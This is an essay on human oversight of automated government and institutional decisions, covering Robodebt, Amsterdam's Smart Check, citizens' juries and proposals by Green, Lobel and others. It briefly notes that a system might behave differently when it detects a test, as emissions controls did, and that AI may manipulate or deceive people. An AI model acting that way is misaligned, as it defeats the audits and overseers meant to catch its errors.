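People who are ill, short of money or unused to dealing with officials may find it hardest to appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond to Robodebt letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The scheme was supposed to exclude or help some vulnerable people, but the markers on their files often lapsed. An agency that repairs its software only in response to appeals will tend to start with the errors that affect people confident enough to appeal.

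Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' interviews agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One proposed that the city contact people and discuss the evidence before sending any warning.

Automatic reconsideration would remove much of this burden. Once an agency knows that a rule is faulty, it can reopen every affected case without waiting for people to apply. It can also reconsider a decision before it takes effect. The hiring tool described above has a mode that sends suspicious rejections to a person before they become final. But both measures reach only errors that a person or system has detected, so people affected by undetected errors still have to raise them.

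A 16-week wait for an answer is much easier to bear if the agency is not taking money from each payment in the meantime. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it to. Some people will dispute valid debts to gain time, which costs the agency something, but it can still collect those debts later. A larger weakness is that pausing recovery protects only people who object. A rule requiring the agency to have proper evidence before it claims a debt would better protect someone too distressed to open the letter.

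Collective complaints let people share the work and notice patterns. Participants in a study by Yurrita and colleagues generally wanted to resolve their own cases individually but thought it would be more feasible to challenge the system as a group. Collective complaints can work quickly. In 2020, an algorithm gave about 40% of students in England lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted. Students learned this at the same time as their classmates, and the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days. In contrast, Robodebt's recipients got separate letters about their individual debts and could easily believe that the mistake was their own.

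Groups still need someone to organise them and pay for legal help. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider the work that legal aid commissions and community legal centres did during Robodebt when next reviewing their funding. It also suggested a dedicated telephone line for advocates, who see many people's letters and so are more likely to recognise a shared fault.

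## Can public participation make up for weak individual review?

Public participation cannot make up for weak individual review because reviewers look for errors in particular decisions, while the public can help decide what a system should aim for, which errors matter most and whether anyone should use it. People can raise these broader questions through collective complaints after the harm has begun. Participation is meant to let them do so earlier, though so far they have had more influence over how systems are designed than over whether they are used.

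### Rahwan's social contract for algorithms

According to *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017), a human in the loop can spot misbehaviour, such as a credit system refusing an adult because someone mistyped their age, and gives others someone to hold accountable. This is enough when everyone wants the same thing from the system. For example, the pilot, airline and passengers all want the autopilot to land the plane safely, so the pilot only has to judge whether it will.

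One operator is not enough when benefits and costs fall on different people. Software for self-driving cars could protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians. An engineer can try to measure both risks, but the measurements don't settle how much extra danger pedestrians should accept. Rahwan therefore proposes a formula:

society-in-the-loop = human-in-the-loop + social contract

In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement by which people accept a government's power in return for order and protection of their rights. In Rahwan's version, society must agree on trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, and on who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. People must still supervise the system, but they check it against standards set by the public.

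Somebody then has to turn the agreement into instructions for engineers and check that the system follows it. Rahwan thinks reading source code helps little with the check, because discrimination often emerges only when the code runs on real data. Auditors could instead submit invented job applications that differ in one irrelevant detail. A system might behave differently when it detects a test, as some cars' emissions controls have done, so Rahwan also wants continuous monitoring in real use.

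Rahwan compares the timescale of public participation to that of public feedback on legislation. That is too slow to help a claimant whose payment has just stopped. The claimant still needs a competent reviewer or a quick appeal, regardless of what the public agreed earlier.

### Whose values, and who enforces them

For a benefits system, the public could mean claimants, taxpayers or all residents, and these groups may well disagree. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a summary of research on benefit recipients' views, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. Other residents could easily outvote claimants in a city-wide vote, while a panel of claimants alone would leave out the people who pay for the benefits.

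Another objection comes from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that ordinary people cannot inform themselves about every policy question and that public opinion should mainly act as a check on power. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that experts alone cannot dictate a society's values. An expert can estimate how many innocent people a fraud model will send for investigation, but has no special authority to decide how many are acceptable.

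An agreement also needs enforcement. Citizens can vote out a government that ignores them, but they have no such power over a company's algorithm. Even when a public agency uses an algorithm, elected representatives can oversee it only if they know it exists. *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*, a 2025 position paper by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a cycle in which representatives set limits, agencies report to them, and auditors, ombudsmen and the media investigate independently.

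The authority found that much of this cycle was missing in Dutch local government. Many of the 85 municipal organisations it surveyed had only a limited idea of how many algorithms they used. Fewer than one in ten local audit offices had investigated algorithms in the previous five years. More than half thought they were competent to do so, but many could afford only one or two investigations a year on any subject. A council in that position could set good rules and never learn whether its officials followed them.

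### A food charity's voting algorithm

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to turn people's values directly into software. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff had chosen the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers who delivered it, so the charity had to balance equity against efficiency.

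Over a year, 23 staff, donors, volunteers and members of recipient organisations took part. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation. The researchers used these choices to train a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. The 15 who completed every stage picked the version that represented them better, and ten of them chose the trained model. For each donation, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and a dispatcher makes the final choice from the top 12.

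The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which awards points by position. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Suppose three people rank a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while two people rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The pantry wins by seven points to the shelter's six, although most people put the shelter first. If the school is closed that day and drops out, the shelter wins by three points to two. The rule favours broadly acceptable options, which seems sensible for sharing out food, but choosing a voting rule is a decision about values.

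Nearly all participants wanted the charity's staff to have the most influence, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each had about five times the voting power of each of the eight participants from recipient organisations.

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. *WeBuildAI* compares the results with the dispatchers' actual choices. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all.

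| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm shared food more equally without lengthening the drives. The simulation accounted for opening hours and types of food, but not for whether a volunteer would have accepted each trip. It is less clear that participation produced the gain. Dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently, so almost any software that considered the whole list would probably have spread donations more widely. Choosing recipients at random shared food even more equally, with a Gini index of 32. Isolating the effect of participation would have required a second algorithm designed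 by staff or engineers alone.

Participation clearly shaped the system, though. The staff also learned from it that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed.

Participation also improved acceptance. All participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer, and eight came to view the charity more favourably. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors the volunteer valued most, such as poverty and access to food.

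The charity already wanted an algorithm, and participants did not vote on whether to have one. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that staff at the recipient organisations represented these people's interests because they generally did not know how the donations reached them and the charity had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

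### What citizens' juries chose

A citizens' jury is a small group that roughly mirrors the population, hears expert evidence for several days and reaches a reasoned conclusion. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and sat for five days. The jurors had to choose between three imaginary systems in each of four settings. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

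| Votes out of 36 | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a kidney patient mainly needed to know that there was a match, and could learn the reasons later. In recruitment they cared less about accuracy because they doubted that a job had one best candidate, and they thought a rejected applicant could use an explanation to improve. In criminal justice they worried more about biased data and wanted reasons that an officer could discuss with the offender. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields instead of requiring an explanation everywhere.

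This differs from what professionals tend to say. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of responding doctors preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked to give up accuracy for it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that did present the trade-off, had results similar to the juries' verdict on healthcare.

The contrast between the settings may partly reflect the evidence jurors heard. A kidney patient and a stroke support worker spoke about the medical systems, but the speakers on the other systems were recruiters and criminal-justice experts, who would use the software. Jurors might have chosen differently after hearing from a rejected applicant. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one.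 The trade-off also doesn't always exist, because a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one.

The juries had no real system to change or reject, but their findings informed guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance advises organisations to consider context when they explain AI decisions. The regulator had helped to fund the juries before the guidance was finalised.

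### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, the people consulted objected to the whole project. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a task caseworkers were doing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city chose a model whose workings people can inspect, left out gender, nationality and age, and tested for bias. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

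The design also included three stages of human review. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff received training and instructions to guard against automation bias.

In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications the city later ran through the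 model would be fraudulent. Better reviewers could not have answered this objection, because the council objected to profiling and investigating honest people, even if every final decision was correct.

The city went ahead. In May 2022 its first tests found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much the verdict on such a model depends on the definition of fairness. These are its figures for the first model:

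| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first two measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. A model generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once when groups differ in how often their applications need investigation. City officials chose the first measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. Their choice is defensible, but Rahwan wants society to settle this kind of trade-off. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, later said that politicians had still not debated what counts as bias or when profiling is justified.

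The data scientists then changed the weights of cases in the training data, which removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants in tests. But in the live pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. Lighthouse Reports suggests that raising the score needed for a flag would easily have reduced investigations, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

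In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because of the test results, although some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a biased algorithm to the city council, and that some parties would have been right to object. The prospect of answering to elected politicians therefore seems to have mattered more to the decision than the Participation Council's letter of 20 months earlier, though participation had changed the system itself.

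The decision did not make the process fair. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The city did not give up on algorithms in general either. A month before the decision, it had told its auditor that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The public register is also still misleading. It marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the system as fairer and more effective than the old method, so people who rely on the register to monitor the city would not learn that the pilot failed.

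### Workers' representatives

Lee and colleagues trace participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1960s, where it aimed to involve workers in planning their jobs and workplaces. Automated decisions can now affect workers directly, as when software allocates shifts or rates performance, and workers may also be the ones who review such decisions. The Polish counsellors, who had five minutes per interview, could have told the ministry that they would not have time to check the profiles.

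Representatives can ask for things that an individual employee would struggle to get, such as a minimum time per case or protection for staff who override the system in good faith. Their influence depends on their legal powers. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the staff, before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Workers can therefore influence the system, and the decision to use it, before it starts running. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers' representatives the right to be informed and consulted, which is weaker because the employer can go ahead despite their objections.

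Even bodies with strong powers represent only some of the people affected. A works council represents employees, so it may have little reason to defend job applicants rejected by hiring software. Staff in a benefits office might also bargain for a lighter review workload, which would suit them better than it would suit claimants.

### When consultation legitimises a decision already taken

Consultation can make a decision look legitimate when the organisation has already made it. Amsterdam could truthfully say that it had consulted benefit recipients, although it continued against their advice. Some participants felt more sympathy for the food charity. Lee and colleagues value this sympathy because it can make people more tolerant of difficult trade-offs, but the same tolerance would also help an organisation with a bad algorithm.

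Supporters of participation reply that it needs real power and has to start early. Contributors to Tech Policy Press argue that it should have a clear target that public input could change, such as a particular model, rule or deployment. The researcher Meg Young wants affected communities to identify the problems that technology should solve. In Amsterdam, members of the Participation Council were more worried about the cost of living and the paperwork required for benefits. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such suggestions had little chance of being adopted by autumn 2021, because the city was already two years into designing a fraud model.

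City council members learned of the pilot even later, in March 2023, the month in which officials planned to start it. IJmker felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. Two months later, the city surveyed residents about whether and how they wanted to take part in decisions about its algorithms, as openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* describes.

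Late objections can still stop a system if enough people make them. Boston dropped software for scheduling school start times after a public backlash. Its designers had tried to reduce racial disparities but, according to Lee and colleagues, had overlooked other things that mattered to families and schools. Earlier consultation might have spared the designers the work or produced a schedule people could accept.

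Binding power is harder to design than early consultation. A veto for the Participation Council would have let 15 unelected people overrule the city government, and Smart Check's project manager doubted that the council's members would ever have approved Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) sets rules for an advisory council of benefit clients that can give advice unasked. The council can therefore raise a concern early, but advice alone cannot stop a project.

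A middle course would require officials to answer the affected group's objections in public and then put the project to a vote of the elected council, similar to Ben Green's proposal for democratic approval. A majority could still approve a system that mistreats a minority, so the vote could not replace bias tests or legal rights. None of these cases tried this, and the argument for it is based mainly on what went wrong without it.

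The public could also help set the conditions for ending a pilot. Amsterdam had decided to judge Smart Check on whether it treated groups fairly and outperformed caseworkers, and the model failed on both. Residents and claimants could have helped decide beforehand how many wrongful investigations would be too many.

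## Should policy oversee institutions instead of relying on individual reviewers?

Policy should oversee institutions, because they choose the software, set the reviewer's workload and decide what happens after an error. Individual reviewers are still necessary. Many current rules let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person checks it, but the main proposals would require the agency to show first that the check works. However, institutions can also approve systems without properly examining them, and experience in Canada and the Netherlands suggests that many systems never appear in the public record.

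### What human control is for

Koulu asks why policymakers kept prescribing human control after decades of research had shown its limits. Either they had false beliefs about it, or it served another purpose. To find out, Koulu read three EU policy documents on AI, including the ethics guidelines that an expert group published in April 2019, and worked backwards from the solutions they proposed to the problems those solutions implied.

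Proposing a human overseer as the solution implies that the problem is a machine acting by itself, and the documents do describe AI this way. The guidelines warn that AI systems may manipulate and deceive people, but hardly mention the people who design, buy and run the systems. The documents also don't discuss what expertise an overseer needs or whether overseers can do the job. Koulu concludes that human control is there largely to make automated decisions legitimate, and that the documents use it to justify more automation.

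A close reading of three non-binding documents cannot establish what their drafters intended, and the drafters may not have known the research. The observation that the documents leave people out matters either way, because a policy that treats technology as the source of harm does little to address a manager who sets impossible targets.

Koulu also explains why a weak idea like human oversight can last. Writing a right to human oversight into law is much easier than settling who should have power over automated systems. Once the right is in law, lawyers argue about how to apply it rather than whether it works.

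### A survey of 41 policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk scores. Green sorted them by what the human overseer is expected to do.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
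|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | The EU's data protection regulation | Token human involvement can be enough to avoid the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Manuals for American risk scores | People often override scores in harmful ways |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

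The documents in the last group suggest that for human input to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Green replies that many officials already have this authority and use it badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that training does not eliminate automation bias. Even people who do not simply defer to a risk score give more weight to risk and less to other considerations after seeing one.

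Green searched for recent laws and chose the ten American documents because they concerned two controversial types of tool, so the survey is not a representative sample. It is good evidence that policymakers in many places made the same assumption, but it can't show how common each approach is.

Green's first criticism, that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, holds up fairly well as a default assumption but is too strong as a universal rule. Green mentions the Pennsylvania child-welfare staff only briefly, and later studies found a minority of judges who outperformed the algorithm they overrode. An agency with reviewers like these should be able to keep them if it can show that they help.

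### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

Green also argues that human oversight makes people feel safe about algorithms that nobody should use. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, finding that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any.

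To argue that a score may sway a close case without dictating the result, the court needed evidence that judges let the score sway the right cases. A general instruction to use discretion does not provide that evidence.

Oversight also shifts blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but senior people had chosen to give them a tool that produced mostly false leads.

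Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would do harm, because they would make it harder to object to systems that are unjust even when they work well, such as police facial recognition. This argument applies only when there is another reason to think the system unjust. Few people object in principle to software that adds up a family's income, so better review of its decisions would be an improvement.

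### Green's remedy

Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would first check for red lines, which are uses that no amount of accuracy or review could make acceptable. If the algorithm crossed none, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous, transparent tests have shown it to be accurate and fair enough for the stakes, regardless of how people feel about it.

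| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

Converting monthly pay into weekly pay would go in the bottom left, and deciding whether a parent's illness excuses a missed deadline would go on the right. Many decisions involve both kinds of task, so an agency would often have to classify the parts separately.

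If people and software are to work together, the agency must then test them together. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, followed by laboratory tests with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if the results suggested that it would improve decisions, and would keep monitoring it afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. When Green wrote, none of the policies in the survey required testing people and the algorithm together before launch.

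In the second stage, the agency publishes its case and seeks approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's permission before using it. American state and federal agencies could adapt their procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them. Courts can review whether agencies followed these steps.

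The laboratory tests in Green's proposal are a weak point. A simplified experiment might leave out the extra records that helped staff in Pennsylvania catch errors. A reviewer could also work carefully during an hour-long test but stop checking after three months on the job. The monitoring requirement is therefore as important as the test before launch.

Another objection is that the default favours existing human decisions, which may be worse than the algorithm's. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its work in other ways. That is true, but someone has to make those reforms, and Amsterdam went back to its old method after stopping Smart Check.

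### The MABA-MABA trap

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call the mistake that Koulu finds in EU policy the "MABA-MABA trap". The name stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", after lists like Fitts's. Policymakers fall into the trap when they see that software lacks something, such as flexibility, and add a person to supply it, forgetting that the person will work differently once the software is there.

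Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds, at times without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud finding.

The figures seem to show that reviewers helped a great deal, but the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways because nobody assigned reviewers at random. Even if reviewers accounted for the whole difference, 440 of every 1,000 people they accused would still have been innocent. A state that only added reviewers would have left most of the problem for the designers of the fraud rules to fix.

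Crootof and colleagues argue that a regulator has to decide what role the person involved in an automated decision should serve, and they list nine possibilities. The person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, or give reasons for a decision. They may also protect the dignity of the people affected, answer for the result, or slow the process down. The remaining roles are to represent human values, link the system to its users, and keep a job.

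These roles need different people and different measures of success. A reviewer meant to slow down police surveillance succeeds when the police run fewer searches, while one who corrects errors might need to work quickly. Someone who explains decisions to claimants has to meet them. If a law requires only that a human be involved, nobody can tell later whether it worked.

Reviewers also need an organisation that lets them correct an algorithm's errors. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids. The company behind the risk score insists that it does not replace a doctor's judgement. Researchers worry that the score wrongly flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs. Doctors are formally free to disregard a score they think is wrong, but those who ignore a high score risk prosecution for overprescribing, which gives them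 a strong reason to defer to it.

Crootof and colleagues would regulate the person and machine as one system, as some governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A government that wanted human review of police facial recognition could limit its purchases to software that meets a minimum accuracy standard and has passed tests of human intervention. It could also mandate training, protect reviewers who report problems, and audit results. The researchers add that such detailed rules are costly and that other measures may serve the same goal better. For example, a right to contest a decision may protect people's dignity more than a reviewer they never see.

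In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein says that much of this debate still treats human oversight as one thing. Goldenfein distinguishes laws that call for a final decision-maker, a system operator or a "supply chain input", each with its own relationship to the employer. In this account, organisations use oversight rules to balance efficiency, compliance and liability. A regulator who wants to know why a reviewer is there should therefore look at the employment contract and the division of liability as well as what the reviewer sees on screen.

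### Making the reviewer pass a test

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, an article in The Parliament Magazine proposed requiring companies to run randomised controlled trials of human oversight for each high-risk system, as part of the checks they must do before selling it. If a system produced or worsened biases that reviewers could not prevent, nobody could use it in that form. The article describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

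Such a trial is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company uses 400 cases to test the reviewer from the break-even example, who has a hit rate of 40% and a false override rate of 5%. To save time, the company makes the system's output wrong in half of the cases.

| | Test with half the outputs wrong | Real use with 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 50% | 95% |
| Accuracy with review | 67.5% | 92.25% |

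A reviewer can do well in a test where errors are common, then make the real system worse because errors there are rarer. Regulators would have to recalculate the results for the error rate expected in use. Even the recalculated results may overstate the reviewer's performance, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. A company that wants to pass could also give reviewers ten minutes per case in the trial when real staff will have two, so companies should have to use the system under the same conditions as the test.

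A trial can't measure accuracy when nobody learns the right answer, as with rejected job applicants, whose performance in the job is never seen. A trial could still show whether reviewers treat otherwise identical applications differently depending on the applicant's gender or race, and whether they notice missing documents. A legislator would have to decide whether that evidence is enough to allow the system.

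### Three ways to connect a person and a machine

A law might also specify how much a reviewer can influence the computation. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a concept from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if the possible results depend on the answer, so requesting an opinion and then ignoring it does not count.

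They distinguish three set-ups by the number of real questions:

| Set-up | Real questions | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, though the person can stop the process | The software calculates a debt, and a caseworker can only let the notice go out or block it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the result | The software offers several ways of treating irregular income, and the caseworker picks one |
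| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The software asks whether a pay slip is monthly, continues, then asks whether the job has ended, and so on |

In mathematical terms, the software in the first set-up computes a fixed function that does not depend on the person. The second set-up is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the whole problem into one question and returns the answer unchanged. The third is a Turing reduction, in which each answer can affect the machine's later steps and questions.

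The distinction can be hard to see from outside. A program could ask 20 yes-or-no questions or present one list with an entry for every combination of answers. The two designs are formally similar, but the list would have more than a million entries, too many for anyone to use. Regulators would therefore need to consider what the person can manage as well as how the program is structured.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and so breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But they see an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. If a caseworker only picks from a final list, the caseworker's contribution is clear, but the computation behind the list stays opaque. If the caseworker and the machine exchange 20 questions and answers,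 an outsider can follow the process better but will struggle to say which step caused any harm.

The trade-off is plausible, but Chiodo and colleagues argue for it informally and do not prove it. Good records could make it less severe. If the office stores every answer, an investigator can rerun the program with one answer changed at a time and see whether the result changes, which takes 20 reruns for 20 answers. Some uncertainty would remain, because the method fails when several answers matter only in combination or when a different answer would have led to different questions.

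Clear attribution of responsibility can also be unfair. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while an employee sat at the wheel to monitor it. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but misclassified her, and it warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues identify failures in the software, the interface, the workflow and the company's safety culture, yet the law held the employee responsible, not Uber. They suggest that courts could instead divide liability, as British judges did when workers developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Each employer paid in proportion to its share of the exposure, although nobody could prove which one had caused the disease.

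The classification describes how much influence a person has, not how well they use it. A set-up in which a tired caseworker answers 20 questions badly would still count as involved interaction. The classification would help a regulator reject designs in which the reviewer cannot affect the result, but the remaining designs would still need testing.

### The case for removing the reviewer

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, criticises policymakers for insisting more on human decisions as the stakes rise, even where machines are safer or more accurate. Many proposals would ban or restrict AI, but almost none would require it. Where automation outperforms humans, Lobel wants people to have a right to demand it and organisations to have a duty to provide it. Lobel also thinks the law should forbid human intervention in some circumstances.

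This argument is strong when the human alternative is slow or unavailable. Many Americans can legally clear an old criminal record but never do, because they would have to apply. A state that searched its files and cleared every eligible record automatically would help them far more than one that offered careful human review to those who asked. Lobel also objects that critics judge AI only by its failures. A fair comparison would be with the people who would otherwise decide, and would cover performance, access, opacity, how easily failures can be detected, the capacity to improve, and liability.

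The break-even test partly supports Lobel, because a reviewer who fails it and serves no other purpose harms the people the rule is meant to protect. Green would also leave a trustworthy algorithm largely alone when a decision needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

Some of Lobel's examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if the autopilot is on, but trained pilots remain on board and, unlike welfare or sentencing decisions, flying a plane involves no conflict over whose interests count. Lobel also cites the US road safety agency's figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. Green notes that blaming drivers obscures the role of car makers and traffic engineers, and the figure does not show how many crashes self-driving cars would avoid or cause.

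Lobel also says COMPAS-style tools reduce overall racial bias. But in Kentucky, judges' overrides added a disparity to the one already in the score. A tool can look fairer than judges in a simulation and still make outcomes less fair once judges use it.

Green and Lobel disagree mostly about the burden of proof. Green puts it on an agency that wants to use an algorithm, while Lobel worries about the harm done by delay. An agency could address both concerns by comparing staff alone, software alone, and the two together on the same cases, and publishing the results. The comparison should also include dividing the cases between staff and software, which did best in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

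### The case for a human decision anyway

Some people would want a human decision even if it were less accurate, and one reason is that a human can show mercy. A merciful official accepts that a rule applies to someone but departs from it because the result would be too harsh. If a claimant missed a deadline because her child was dying, the software's finding that she missed it is correct. Because the break-even calculation tests accuracy, an official who excuses her is counted as changing a correct output into a wrong one.

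This is a serious objection to relying on accuracy alone. Mercy also seems hard to program, because it is meant for cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. Crootof and colleagues report the view that only people can judge what is fair in such cases. They add that legal systems gain legitimacy when people can tell their own story, which requires someone to listen. Green likewise holds that justice for an individual requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context.

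Accountability is another reason. A citizen can ask an official to explain a decision, complain to the official's superior and vote against the government that employed the official, but software can't be dismissed or shamed.

These arguments support a decision by an official who hears the claimant and may depart from the rule, but they do not support a quick check of a score. Even then, officials can use their discretion unequally, since they may find it easier to sympathise with people like themselves. A court or agency that values mercy should therefore record why officials grant it and check who receives it.

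The arguments also don't clearly support a right to a human decision in every case. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Someone whose income the software has misread needs the figure corrected rather than mercy from an official. A sensible compromise is to let software apply clear rules and give everyone easy access to an official who can make exceptions. This costs less than human review of every decision and lets officials spend their time on people who have something to say. It still leaves out people who never ask, so the agency would have to look for them in cases with especially harsh results.

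### Can institutions oversee themselves?

Moving oversight to institutions will achieve little if they treat it as a formality. An agency that has already bought a system has a strong incentive to describe it favourably. The officials who read its assessment may have little time, no access to the software and nobody to contradict the agency. They would then be in much the same position as the caseworker they were meant to replace, and one careless approval could affect a million people.

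*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for the means of preventing failures before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for governance and for work that finds and repairs failures afterwards. Someone who oversees a system from a distance can prevent harm only if a control exists for them to use and they understand the system well enough to notice that something is wrong. For example, Parliament cannot stop a faulty benefits system by reading an annual report if no official has the power to switch it off.

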